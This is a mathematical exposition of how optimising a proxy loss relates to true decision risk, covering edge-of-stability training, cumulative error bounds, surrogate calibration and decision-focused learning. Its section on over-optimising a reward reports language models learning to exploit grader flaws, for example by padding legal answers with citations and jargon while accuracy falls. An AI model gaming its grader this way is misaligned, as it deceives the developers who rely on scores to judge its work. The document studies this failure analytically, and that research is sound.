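Σ is inversely proportional to batch size. With random batches of eight, the noise term falls to 9η² and the limit on η for D rises to 0.29. Bringing the targets closer together also raises this limit. With the previous section's targets, (1, 3) and (3, −1), single-example steps lower D on average for η up to 0.23.

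### Training at the edge of stability

All the guarantees above need a smoothness constant, which neither Kong and Fresca nor Shen's language-model experiments provide. A more basic problem is that, in experiments on neural networks, the curvature tends to rise until the guarantee fails.

For a loss of ½Sx², a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If the curvature S is greater than 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set and tracked the sharpness of the training loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction (*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, 2021). The sharpness usually rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over long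 ones.

Smaller steps don't usually avoid this regime. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the step size during training, the sharpness immediately began rising towards the higher threshold. It stayed below the threshold throughout training only when the steps were very small. They calculated that training one image classifier with such small steps would take at least 16,622 updates, whereas it took 329 with a step size of 0.16.

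At the edge of stability, the descent bound no longer guarantees even a proxy gain. For a step on the population loss, that guarantee requires β_L to be below 2/η, and the sharpness has already reached that value. A guaranteed decision gain requires β_D to be below 2c/η. Since the sharpness of L is about 2/η, the steepest curvature of D must be less than c times the sharpness of L. The experiments measured only the training loss, so they don't show whether this holds. However, L and D both depend on the same network's outputs, so D probably also curves steeply in many of the directions where L does.

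The first-order rule still holds for short enough steps, but developers take steps that are too long for it, and the gain from a single step is a poor guide to overall progress. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training still makes progress. The parameters bounce back and forth across a steep valley, and most of the gradient goes into this movement, which cancels out over time. When the parameters are displaced by x along the steepest direction, the gradient includes an extra term of ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness, which is the curvature in that direction. Each step therefore also reduces the sharpness, and larger oscillations reduce it faster, which brings it back down before training diverges.

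They average out the oscillations to get a smooth path, the central flow, which describes the overall movement. The loss never rises along this path, but it falls no faster than it would if the parameters followed the gradient in infinitely small steps. They derive the path informally, for training on the full dataset, and check it numerically. It closely predicts the long-run course of training for several types of network, but is less accurate at high learning rates.

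The decision risk can still rise along the central flow. The flow follows only the part of −g_L that doesn't push the sharpness above 2/η, so the first-order test must compare g_D with the corresponding part of g_L instead of the whole gradient. In the earlier Adam example, g_L = (3, 1) and g_D = (1, −2), with inner product 1. Suppose the sharpness has reached 2/η, depends only on the first parameter, and would rise under a step on L. The flow then keeps only the (0, 1) part of g_L, whose inner product with g_D is −2, so L falls and D rises.

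The oscillations also affect D. Cohen and colleagues show that the average of any smooth function of the parameters is about its value on the central flow plus ½tr(HΣ), where H is the function's Hessian and Σ is the covariance of the parameters' oscillations. This has the same form as the noise term, but Σ here describes the parameters' own movement, so there is no factor of η². If D curves upwards in the oscillating directions, the model during training is on average worse than it would be on the central flow. Averaging the parameters over recent steps, or lowering the learning rate at the end of training, brings the model closer to the central flow and should remove much of this gap.

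Developers of large models normally use minibatches and Adam, which change the threshold. For minibatch training, *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) relates stability to "batch sharpness", the curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient. Training can be unstable when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η, even if the sharpness of the full loss does not. In experiments in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), batch sharpness clustered near 2/η at three batch sizes.

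With Adam, the relevant sharpness is the sharpness after Adam rescales each parameter. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives its threshold as 2/η times (1 + m)/(1 − m), where m is the momentum setting. At the common setting of m = 0.9, this is 19 times the threshold without momentum. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the rescaled sharpness stays at its threshold.

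Curvature also appears to have risen during the training of a large language model, OLMo-2 7B. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) evaluated saved checkpoints of the model using a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute. The measure fell rapidly early in pre-training on 4 trillion tokens, then rose through the rest of pre-training and a further stage on 50 billion tokens. A smoothness constant estimated after the early fall would therefore probably have been too low later in training, although this doesn't show that the model was at the edge of stability.

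## How do the errors add up over many updates?

The decision gain from a step depends on the gradients at the point where the step starts, and both gradients change as the model moves. A run of updates can therefore help at first and do harm later. The two-parameter example does this if gradient descent on L continues from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. Each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance to (2, 1), the minimum of L. If q = 0.9^t is the share of the distance left after t updates, then

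L = 2.5q²

D = 5q² − 6q + 3

| Updates | Proxy loss L | Decision risk D | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.03 | 1.65 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 1.20 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.52 | −0.28 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 2.06 | −0.38 |
| 30 | 0.004 | 2.75 | −0.43 |

L falls at every update. D falls for the first five updates, to about 1.20, and then rises. It is above its starting value from update 16 onward and tends to 3. As with a single long step, the harm from moving in y is negligible at first and dominates later. The cosine changes sign when q passes 0.6, just before the fifth update.

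### The cumulative bound

Shen extends the one-step comparison of U with cΛ to a whole run. For step t, with gradient g_t and step size η_t,

U_t − cΛ_t = η_t⟨g_D,t − c g_L,t, g_t⟩ + e_t

where e_t is the curvature error, which has the same limit as in the one-step bound. Now add this up over T steps with the same c throughout. Since Λ_t = L(θ_t) − L(θ_{t+1}), every intermediate value of L appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the first and last remain. The same happens to D. Bounding each inner product by the product of the two lengths gives

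|(D₀ − D_T) − c(L₀ − L_T)| ≤ Σ η_t‖g_D,t − c g_L,t‖‖g_t‖ + ½ Σ η_t²(β_D + cβ_L)‖g_t‖²

The first sum is the accumulated misalignment and the second is the accumulated curvature. If c(L₀ − L_T) is larger than the right-hand side, the run as a whole has lowered the decision risk. This holds even if the developer picks each training example based on earlier results. However, L and D must stay the same functions throughout, and this condition can fail when the loss depends on responses that the changing model produces.

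In the example, with c = 0.8, the bound guarantees a decision gain only for the first update, where the scaled proxy gain is 0.38 and the allowance for error is 0.37. After two updates, the allowance (0.78) exceeds the scaled proxy gain (0.69). The real gain lasts for 15 updates.

Much of the bound's looseness comes from replacing inner products with lengths. Shen also gives a tighter version that adds up the signed misalignment terms before taking the absolute value, and it guarantees a gain for up to eight updates. The difference can be far larger when each step uses a single example. With the widely separated targets from earlier, the two examples' errors are equal and opposite at the start, so alternating between the examples nearly cancels the errors while the model stays close to its starting point. The bound still adds the full allowance at every step. In Shen's language-model experiment,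 the real discrepancy after 50 updates was about 0.4 per cent of the summed misalignment term. A persistent error, such as the drift in y, does not cancel.

Choosing the best c at each step makes each misalignment term as small as possible. In the example, the best values are 0.80, 0.67, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.17 for the first five steps, and zero after that. But the sum on the left then becomes Σc_tΛ_t, a weighted sum of proxy gains that no longer telescopes, so the total fall in L doesn't determine it. If L falls by 3 while c is 0.1 and later rises by 1 while c is 1, L has fallen by 2 overall, but the weighted sum is −0.7. To compute the weighted sum, a developer would need the decision gradient at every step.

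### When the proxy gradient is a biased estimate

Another way to analyse a long run is to treat the proxy gradient as an inaccurate estimate of the decision gradient. Suppose that at every step g is within a distance δ of g_D, and that η is at most 1/β_D. The descent lemma then gives

U ≥ η⟨g_D, g⟩ − ½η‖g‖²

Expanding ‖g − g_D‖² shows that the right-hand side equals ½η(‖g_D‖² − ‖g − g_D‖²), so

U ≥ ½η(‖g_D‖² − δ²)

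Each step is certain to help while the decision gradient is longer than δ. Once it is shorter, the guarantee is gone. Summing over T steps and writing D_min for the lowest possible decision risk gives

average of ‖g_D‖² ≤ δ² + 2(D₀ − D_min)/(ηT)

Longer training shrinks the last term but doesn't change δ². *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) proves a more general inequality that includes minibatch noise. The noise adds a term proportional to the step size, so smaller steps reduce that term but not the bias. *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) finds that for convex functions that may have kinks, the bound on excess loss similarly falls only to a level proportional to δ.

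In general the floor can't be lowered. If the error is the same vector b everywhere, training stops where g_D = −b, and the decision gradient there has length exactly δ. At a minimum of the proxy loss L, the proxy gradient is zero, so the error is as long as the decision gradient. In the two-parameter example, the error grows from 1 at the start to 6 at the minimum of L. Even if we use the actual error at each step instead of a fixed δ, the inequality guarantees improvement for only the first three updates.

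The guarantee holds for every update if the error always stays below c‖g_D‖ for some fixed c < 1. The decision gradient g_D then tends to zero. But this condition fails if the proxy gradient is zero anywhere the decision gradient is not.

A constant error is easy to correct if the developer can occasionally measure the real gradient. For example, the proxy ½[(x − 2)² + 6(y − 1)²] has the same curvature as D but its minimum is in the wrong place. Its gradient differs from that of D by (0, −6) everywhere, so one measurement is enough to correct every later step. In *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023) turn this into an algorithm that uses each noisy gradient of the real objective to correct the proxy, then does most of its optimization on the corrected proxy. For convex objectives, they prove that the number of real gradients needed depends on how much the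 two Hessians differ, not on whether the minima are close. In the running example, the curvatures along y are 1 and 6, so a correction stops being exact as soon as y changes.

### Harm that is absent at the start

The decision gradient can also be zero at the start, so that first-order tests detect nothing, and the harm appears only as the model moves. Consider

L = −x − γxy

D = ½λy²

with γ and λ positive. Here x could stand for skill at a new task and y for a change that damages safety. At (0, 0) the proxy gradient is (−1, 0) and the decision gradient is zero. With very small steps, x grows at the rate 1 + γy and y at the rate γx, because y becomes more useful for the task as x increases. If t is the training time (the sum of the step sizes so far), then early in training x ≈ t, y ≈ ½γt² and

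D ≈ λγ²t⁴/8

With γ = 0.1 and λ = 10, D is 0.0125 at t = 1, 0.20 at t = 2 and 3.29 at t = 4, so each doubling of the training time multiplies the harm by about 16.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is why fine-tuning a safe model on harmless tasks can make it less safe. They measure safety by the average log-probability of ideal responses, so D is the negative of that average. Their fourth-power law rests on three conditions at the starting point:

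1. D curves steeply in a few directions and is almost flat in all the others. They measure the curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to its parameters.
2. The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in the steep directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards the steep directions. Formally, the loss's Hessian times its gradient has a substantial component there.

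They also assume that the starting model already gives ideal responses with exactly the right probabilities. This puts D at its minimum, so no small change can improve safety. An appendix weakens the assumption but still rules out small steps that improve safety. A real model is unlikely to be at such a point. If D had a slope b along y, so that D = by + ½λy², its early change would be about ½bγt². This change grows with the square of time and improves safety if b is negative.

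The proof of the law also has a gap. It shows that movement in the steep directions grows as t², which contributes a loss of order t⁴, but it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger for small t. The gap matters because harm can grow much more slowly even when all three conditions hold. For example, if L stays the same and D = ½λ(y − ½γx²)², D has the same curvature at the start as before, but its valley bends with the training path, and D grows only as t⁸. At t = 4 it is about 0.005 instead of 3.29. Another appendix allows the steep directions to rotate during training and requires the third condition's effect to outweigh the rotation. That would exclude this counterexample, but the t³ term remains.

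Their experiments test parts of the account. To check the first condition, they estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses and found a few large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop. This is weak evidence because the estimate can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues if each response contributes one gradient.

Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Another language model rated the harmfulness of their answers to 520 dangerous requests on a scale from 1 to 5. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, bad medical advice raised Llama's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.65, while 100 school maths problems raised it only to 1.38. An "overlap score", which measures how far the weights moved in the directions where safety is sensitive, was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. However, the same maths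 problems raised Qwen's rating from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.86 it reached after bad medical advice, although Springer and colleagues report much lower overlap for the benign datasets. The overlap score also did not predict harm when they used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

The experiments did not measure the third condition, which would have taken too much computation, or track how harm grew with training time. They therefore support a link between safety and certain directions in the weights, but leave the fourth-power law untested.

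### Over-optimising a reward

Researchers have studied turning points most closely where the proxy is a score for the model's responses. The covariance rule holds throughout training if the covariance is computed over the policy's current responses, so the true reward peaks when the covariance between score and reward reaches zero.

Suppose a model gives an ordinary wrong answer with probability 0.5, a right answer with probability 0.499, and a wrong answer that exploits a flaw in the grader with probability 0.001. The grader scores these 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

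| Tilt t | Right answers | Exploits | Average grader score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 72.3% | 1.1% | 0.75 |
| 1.84 | 80.7% | 6.4% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 53.8% | 43.5% | 1.84 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 2.96 |

The exploit is too rare at first to affect the covariance much, and a small sample of responses would probably miss it. But its probability grows much faster than that of the right answer.

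Gao and colleagues (2022) measured curves of this shape for learned reward models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They plotted the gold reward against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K, which measures how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the original policy. The gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to √K and later declined, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

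If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting towards the reward by t raises the mean reward by tσ² and produces a divergence K of ½t²σ². The gain is therefore σ√(2K), which explains the square root. Aouad and colleagues prove that with independent, normally distributed rewards no policy can gain more than this, and add a second limit that depends on the number of preference comparisons M behind the reward model. Together, the limits make the gain grow roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. To make doubling the divergence worthwhile, a developer would need to roughly square the number of comparisons. In their experiments, they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the formula fitted the results closely (R² of 97 to 99 per cent). The theorem limits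 how much optimisation can gain, so it explains a plateau but doesn't by itself predict a fall.

Karwowski and colleagues (2023) gave a geometric explanation for the fall. They described an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function is a fixed direction, and the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward never changes. But the possible frequencies form a region with flat faces, and once training reaches a face, it can only move along that face. For example, let the proxy reward point along (2, 1) and the true reward along (2, −1), an angle of 53 degrees, and suppose the first coordinate can't exceed 1. Following the proxy from (0, 0) raises the true reward to 1.5 at (1, 0.5). From there the agent can raise the proxy only by increasing the second coordinate, which lowers the true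 reward by one unit for each unit of proxy reward gained.

Recent experiments have found turning points when the graders are language models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a cheap language model marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger language model also graded the trained model on a separate set of questions. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's score on the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger grader's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either grader couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. However, the stronger grader is also a substitute for experts, and its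 errors might change as the trained model's style changes.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a search agent's accuracy by whether its answers exactly matched the reference. The reward also gave points for searching often, citing sources and following a format. Accuracy rose with the reward early in training but later fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, while the reward stayed at about 0.50.

The decline can also start almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy on 84 legal questions fell from 50 per cent at training step 15 to 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of a larger set of 320 questions, and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

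Direct preference optimisation trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it deteriorates in a similar way at higher divergences, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Is a decline inevitable?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) claimed that, under plausible conditions, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually makes things worse. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* restates and criticises their argument. In their model, the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. More of each is better, but resources are limited, and the proxy ignores at least one feature. Fully maximising the proxy then drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible value, because reducing an ignored feature frees resources for one that the proxy counts.

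This alone doesn't show that the result is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a compactness condition, which requires that for any level of true utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Under this condition, true utility eventually falls below any chosen level if some ignored feature can go low enough.

Neth objects to that proviso because a feature's lower limit may prevent the harm. Suppose true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 with neither feature below zero. Maximising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), where true utility is about 4.25. True utility therefore falls if the starting point is (3, 3), where it is 6, but rises if the starting point is (2, 2), where it is 4.

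Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower bound. But the same decline occurs when true utility is compressed into the range from 0 to 1 in a way that preserves the ranking of states.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. If every best feasible state keeps some feature the proxy ignores above its minimum, fully maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. If some ignored feature is also above its minimum now, and every feasible state that minimises it is worse than the current one, fully maximising the proxy leaves the real objective lower than it started. In the example, the first condition holds, but the second holds only for the start at (3, 3).

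These conditions are more convincing than compactness because they identify which trade-offs do harm. But they describe only the end of the process. From (2, 2), an optimiser could first raise x to 4 without changing y, which takes true utility to 6, then reduce y to increase x further. The run's final utility of 4.25 is above its starting value but below its peak, so whether it counts as a failure depends on which of the two is the baseline. In the two-parameter example, D ends up worse by either comparison.

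An imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a grader that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are wrong, but they still rank the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample can't systematically lower the true reward. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who identify four possible patterns when a system picks among sampled answers: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

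Even a noisy grader can remain useful indefinitely. If its scores and the true rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, tilting towards the scores raises the average true reward by ρσ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. When ρ is positive, this gain never shrinks as K grows. The true reward declines only if optimisation can reach outcomes that the proxy scores highly but that are bad by the true measure. The grader experiments suggest that language models often find such outcomes, but the experiments don't provide a general rule for how soon.

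Neth considers replacing the proxy whenever it starts to fail. The survey supports this only in part, since retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but each round helps less. A simpler remedy is to stop when the true objective begins to get worse, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. In the two-parameter example, D first rises at the sixth update, from 1.20 to 1.22, so stopping there would preserve nearly all of the gain. The decline is harder to detect in real models because test scores are noisy. On a test of 84 questions, the size used in *Better Call Reward*, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points.

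## Does a fully minimised proxy guarantee a good decision?

Fully minimising a proxy loss guarantees the best decisions if the loss is calibrated and the model can represent any function of its input. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proves this for classification with two labels, and also bounds how much error can remain when the loss is close to its minimum.

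### Surrogate calibration

Suppose each label y is +1 or −1. The model gives input x a score f(x) and predicts the label with the same sign. Training lowers the average of φ(y·f(x)), where φ could be the squared loss (1 − z)² or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), which support vector machines use. Let L* and D* be the lowest values of L and D that any function f can reach. Some errors may be unavoidable, because the same input can occur with either label. For each φ, Bartlett and colleagues construct a function ψ such that

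ψ(D − D*) ≤ L − L*

Here D is the negative of accuracy, so D − D* is the excess error, the error rate above the lowest possible one.

To find ψ, take a single input whose label is +1 with probability p, where p is above ½. Predicting −1 has an error rate of p instead of 1 − p, so the excess error is θ = 2p − 1. With the squared loss, a score of a costs on average

p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)(1 + a)²

The expected squared loss is lowest at a = 2p − 1, where it equals 4p(1 − p). If the score can't be positive, the best choice is a = 0, which gives a loss of 1. The difference is 1 − 4p(1 − p) = θ², where θ = 2p − 1, so a wrong decision that adds θ to the error rate adds at least θ² to the squared loss. With the hinge loss, the lowest expected loss is 2(1 − p) and the loss at zero is again 1, so the difference is θ. Both θ² and θ are convex functions of θ, so the same inequality holds for averages over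 many inputs.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error if the excess loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.01 |
| Squared | θ² | 0.10 |
| Exponential, exp(−z) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |

Bartlett and colleagues derive θ² for a squared loss that is zero when z is above 1, and *Deep learning* (2021) gives the same function for the ordinary squared loss.

These limits can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose every input has a 0.55 chance of the label +1 and the model scores them all just below zero. Its squared loss is then about 0.01 above the minimum of 0.99, and its error rate is 0.1 above the minimum of 0.45. The excess error is large because the inputs are so ambiguous that a wrong decision barely affects the loss. If p were always above 0.9 or below 0.1, every wrong decision would have a θ of at least 0.8, and θ² would be at least 0.8θ. An excess squared loss of 0.01 would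 then allow an excess error of at most 0.0125.

A loss is calibrated if ψ(θ) is positive for every positive θ. For a convex φ, this only requires φ to be differentiable at zero and slope downwards there. Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a convex loss that isn't calibrated. It equals exp(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and exp(−z) for z > 0, so it has a kink at zero. For any p between ⅓ and ⅔, the score that minimises the expected loss is exactly zero, which doesn't indicate which label is more likely.

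### When the model can't represent every function

These guarantees compare the model with the best of all possible functions. A real model can represent only some of them, and among those, the function that minimises a calibrated loss can make more errors than another. Suppose the model is a straight line, f(x) = wx + b, and half the inputs have x = 0 and label −1, a quarter have x = 1 and label +1, and a quarter have x = 5 and label +1. The line x − 0.5 classifies every input correctly, but the squared loss is lowest for f(x) = (6x − 9)/17, which gives scores of −0.53, −0.18 and 1.24. This line misclassifies the inputs with x = 1, so its error rate is 25 per cent.

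The squared loss penalises scores above 1 even when the label is right, so minimising it gives a shallow line that avoids a very high score at x = 5. The minimum squared loss is 0.47, but any line that classifies all the inputs correctly has a squared loss above 0.5. The hinge loss doesn't have this penalty, and it is zero for the line 2x − 1, which makes no errors.

H-consistency bounds extend the theory to restricted models. H stands for the set of functions that the model can represent, and the bounds compare the model with the best function in H. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves bounds of the form

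ψ_H(D − D_H + M_D) ≤ L − L_H + M_L

where D_H and L_H are the lowest values that functions in H can reach. M_D and M_L are "minimizability gaps". Each is the best average loss that a single function in H can reach, minus the average that would result from choosing the best function in H separately for each input.

In the straight-line example, a line can fit any one of the three inputs perfectly, but no line fits all three, so M_L for the squared loss is the full 0.47. M_D is zero because one line classifies everything correctly. Even at the minimum of L, the bound therefore allows an excess error of √0.47, or 0.69. The actual excess error is 0.25, well within the bound. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes that the extra term disappears when both gaps are zero. The example shows that, besides a perfect classifier, H must contain a single function that minimises the proxy loss on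 every input.

The limits on the model can also change ψ itself. For linear models whose intercept b is between −B and B, Zhong finds that ψ_H for the hinge loss is min(B, 1)·θ. The worst case is an input at zero, where the weights have no effect and the score is b. If B = 0.5 and the gaps are zero, an excess hinge loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to 0.02, twice as much as before.

Zhong also proves that smooth losses typically behave like the squared loss near the minimum, with the allowed error shrinking only as the square root of the excess loss. *Linear-Core Surrogates: Smooth Loss Functions with Linear Rates* (2026) aims to combine smoothness with the hinge loss's faster rate. A loss can have both if it is straight near zero and bends only further out, because a wrong decision then adds loss proportional to θ.

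Zhong shows that when a classifier must give the right label even after an adversary slightly alters the input, the usual convex losses, applied to the worst alteration, have no useful H-consistency bound for most of the model classes people use. Calibration for unrestricted functions isn't always needed. In experiments by Long and Servedio that Zhong cites, some losses that were consistent only for a restricted class did much better than a loss calibrated for unrestricted functions.

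### Predicted costs and a choice of route

The same problem arises when a program uses a model's predictions to make a decision. Suppose a driver can take one of two routes, with true costs of 10 and 11. A model predicts both costs, and the driver takes the route with the lower predicted cost.

| Predicted costs | Squared error | Route taken | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 13) | 8 | First | 10 |
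| (10.6, 10.5) | 0.61 | Second | 11 |

The second set of predictions is far more accurate but leads to the worse choice, because the choice depends only on the order of the predictions. The closest tied prediction to the true costs is (10.5, 10.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Any prediction with a smaller error gives the right choice, but one with a larger error can give either the right or the wrong choice.

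Fully minimising the squared error leads to the best choices if the model can represent the expected cost of every route exactly. If it can't, minimising the squared error may sacrifice accuracy where it matters for the decision. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, test this with a choice between acting and not acting. The expected cost of acting falls in a straight line from 2 at x = 0 to −0.2 at x = 0.55, then stays at −0.2 up to x = 2. All values of x are equally likely, and the model must be a straight line.

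The best rule is to act whenever x is above 0.5, because the cost is negative there. The line 0.5 − x gives this rule. But the line with the lowest squared error is about 0.84 − 0.74x, which is negative only when x is above 1.14, so following it gives up 42 per cent of the possible savings. More data wouldn't help, because this line is already the best fit to the true costs.

### Losses built around the decision

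Training directly on the true cost of the chosen route gives no useful gradient, because this cost, like the accuracy of a model's single most probable answer, stays constant until the choice changes and then jumps. At (10.6, 10.5) its gradient is zero even though the choice is wrong. Averaging over many examples can make the expected cost a smooth function of the parameters, but the individual gradients are still zero almost everywhere, so their average does not give the slope of the expected cost.

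*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas) replaces this cost with SPO+, a convex loss with usable gradients. According to Gupta and Huang, the strongest guarantees for SPO+ require that the model can represent the true expected costs and that the actual costs are distributed symmetrically around them. Under these conditions, fully minimising SPO+ gives the best decisions. With n training examples, the remaining loss from bad decisions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for suitably simple model classes. However, if the model can represent the expected costs, minimising the squared error also gives the best decisions, and Gupta and Huang cite a proof that these decisions can improve faster with more data than those from minimising the observed decision cost directly.

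Their own losses rest on a way to write the true cost of a decision as a slope. Let t be the predicted costs, y the true costs, and V(t) the lowest predicted cost. Adding a tiny multiple λ of y to the predictions doesn't change the choice, unless there is a tie. V therefore rises by λ times the true cost of the chosen route. Measuring this slope over a wider interval, with a chosen width h, gives a loss with useful gradients:

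[V(t + hy) − V(t − hy)] / (2h)

For the predictions (10.6, 10.5) and h = 0.5, the two shifted predictions are (15.6, 16) and (5.6, 5). Their lowest entries are 15.6 and 5, so the loss is 10.6. Its gradient is (1, −1), because the first route has the lowest entry in the first shifted prediction and the second route has the lowest in the other. A gradient step of size 0.06 changes the predictions to (10.54, 10.56), so the first route is now chosen, which is correct. The gradient is non-zero only when the two predictions are within h of each other. A larger h gives a non-zero gradient for more wrong predictions but makes the loss a less accurate substitute for the true cost.

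Gupta and Huang prove their guarantee for a version of the loss that uses V(t) − V(t − hy), divided by h. If costs and decisions are bounded and the predictions are spread out smoothly enough, the average error of this substitute is at most proportional to h. As n grows and h shrinks, the model that minimises the substitute on the training data becomes as good as the best model in its class, even if no model in the class can represent the true costs. For problems with finitely many basic options, like route choice, the gap to the best model shrinks about as fast as 1/√n, provided the model class isn't too complex.

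This loss isn't convex, and finding its minimum can be computationally intractable in the worst case. The theorem applies only to the minimum, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find an equally good model.

Of the losses tested in the simulation with the bent cost line, only the new ones had a shortfall that vanished as the training set grew. SPO+ was almost as sensitive to the model's limits as the squared error was. When the true cost was a straight line, every method had a shortfall below 0.6 per cent with only 20 examples. Gupta and Huang started training on their losses from the SPO+ solution, so the results show that the new losses can improve on that solution, but do not show how well they would do from a random start.

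### Proxy convexity

Calibration assumes that training has already brought the loss close to its minimum. Proxy convexity, which Frei and Gu (2021), in *Proxy Convexity*, introduced, instead connects the steps of gradient descent to a second objective. Training uses L, and there are two other functions, A and B, such that for any two parameter settings θ and θ′

⟨∇L(θ), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ A(θ) − B(θ′)

A is the objective that should become small, and θ′ is a good setting to compare with. If L is convex, the inequality holds with A and B both equal to L. It can also hold when L isn't convex.

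The guarantee comes from tracking the distance to θ′. A gradient step changes the squared distance as follows:

‖θ_t − θ′‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − θ′‖² = 2η⟨∇L(θ_t), θ_t − θ′⟩ − η²‖∇L(θ_t)‖²

Suppose the gradient is never longer than G. By proxy convexity, the right-hand side is at least 2η[A(θ_t) − B(θ′)] − η²G². Summing over T steps and dividing by 2ηT gives

average of A(θ_t) ≤ B(θ′) + ½ηG² + ‖θ₀ − θ′‖²/(2ηT)

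At least one of the models visited does as well as the average. For example, if G and the initial distance are both 1, 100 steps of size 0.1 are enough to reach a model with A at most B(θ′) + 0.1. A can still rise at individual steps, and the last model may not be the best. The result is useful for decisions only if a small A implies a small decision risk and B(θ′) is small for some θ′.

Frei and Gu apply this to a single artificial neuron that outputs max(0, w·x) and is trained on squared error. Its loss isn't convex, and in general gradient descent can't reach the lowest possible loss, F*. But for suitable input distributions, they use proxy convexity to show that gradient descent reaches a loss of at most a constant times √F*. If F* is 0.01, the bound is that constant times 0.1.

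Under a related condition, a small gradient implies a small value of another objective. For classifiers trained on log loss, that objective can be the average probability the model gives to the wrong label. Whenever the model makes an error, it gives the wrong label a probability of at least ½, so the error rate is at most twice this average. The condition holds for some very wide networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values, and for some smaller networks under assumptions about the data. It doesn't hold for neural networks in general.

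### Good endpoints with harmful steps, and the reverse

Training on a calibrated loss can still take harmful steps before it reaches the minimum. In the earlier example, the two routes have true costs of 10 and 11. A model that starts with the predictions (14, 15) makes the right choice. It has a separate parameter for each route, but the second route's input is three times as large as the first's, so the second prediction is 3v, where v is that route's parameter. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, then removes 90 per cent of the second prediction's error at each update but only 10 per cent of the first's.

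After one update the predictions are (13.6, 11.4). The loss has fallen from 16 to 6.56, but the driver now takes the more expensive route. The driver keeps taking it until the 14th update, when the first prediction drops below the second again, and takes the cheaper route from then on. The loss here is convex, so a convex proxy doesn't rule out harmful steps either.

Very small steps can also do harm if the route is chosen at random and the chance of taking the first route rises smoothly with its predicted advantage. At the start, the first route's prediction falls at a rate of 4 per unit of step size and the second's falls at a rate of 36. The first route's predicted advantage therefore shrinks and it is chosen less often, so the expected cost rises to first order in the step size.

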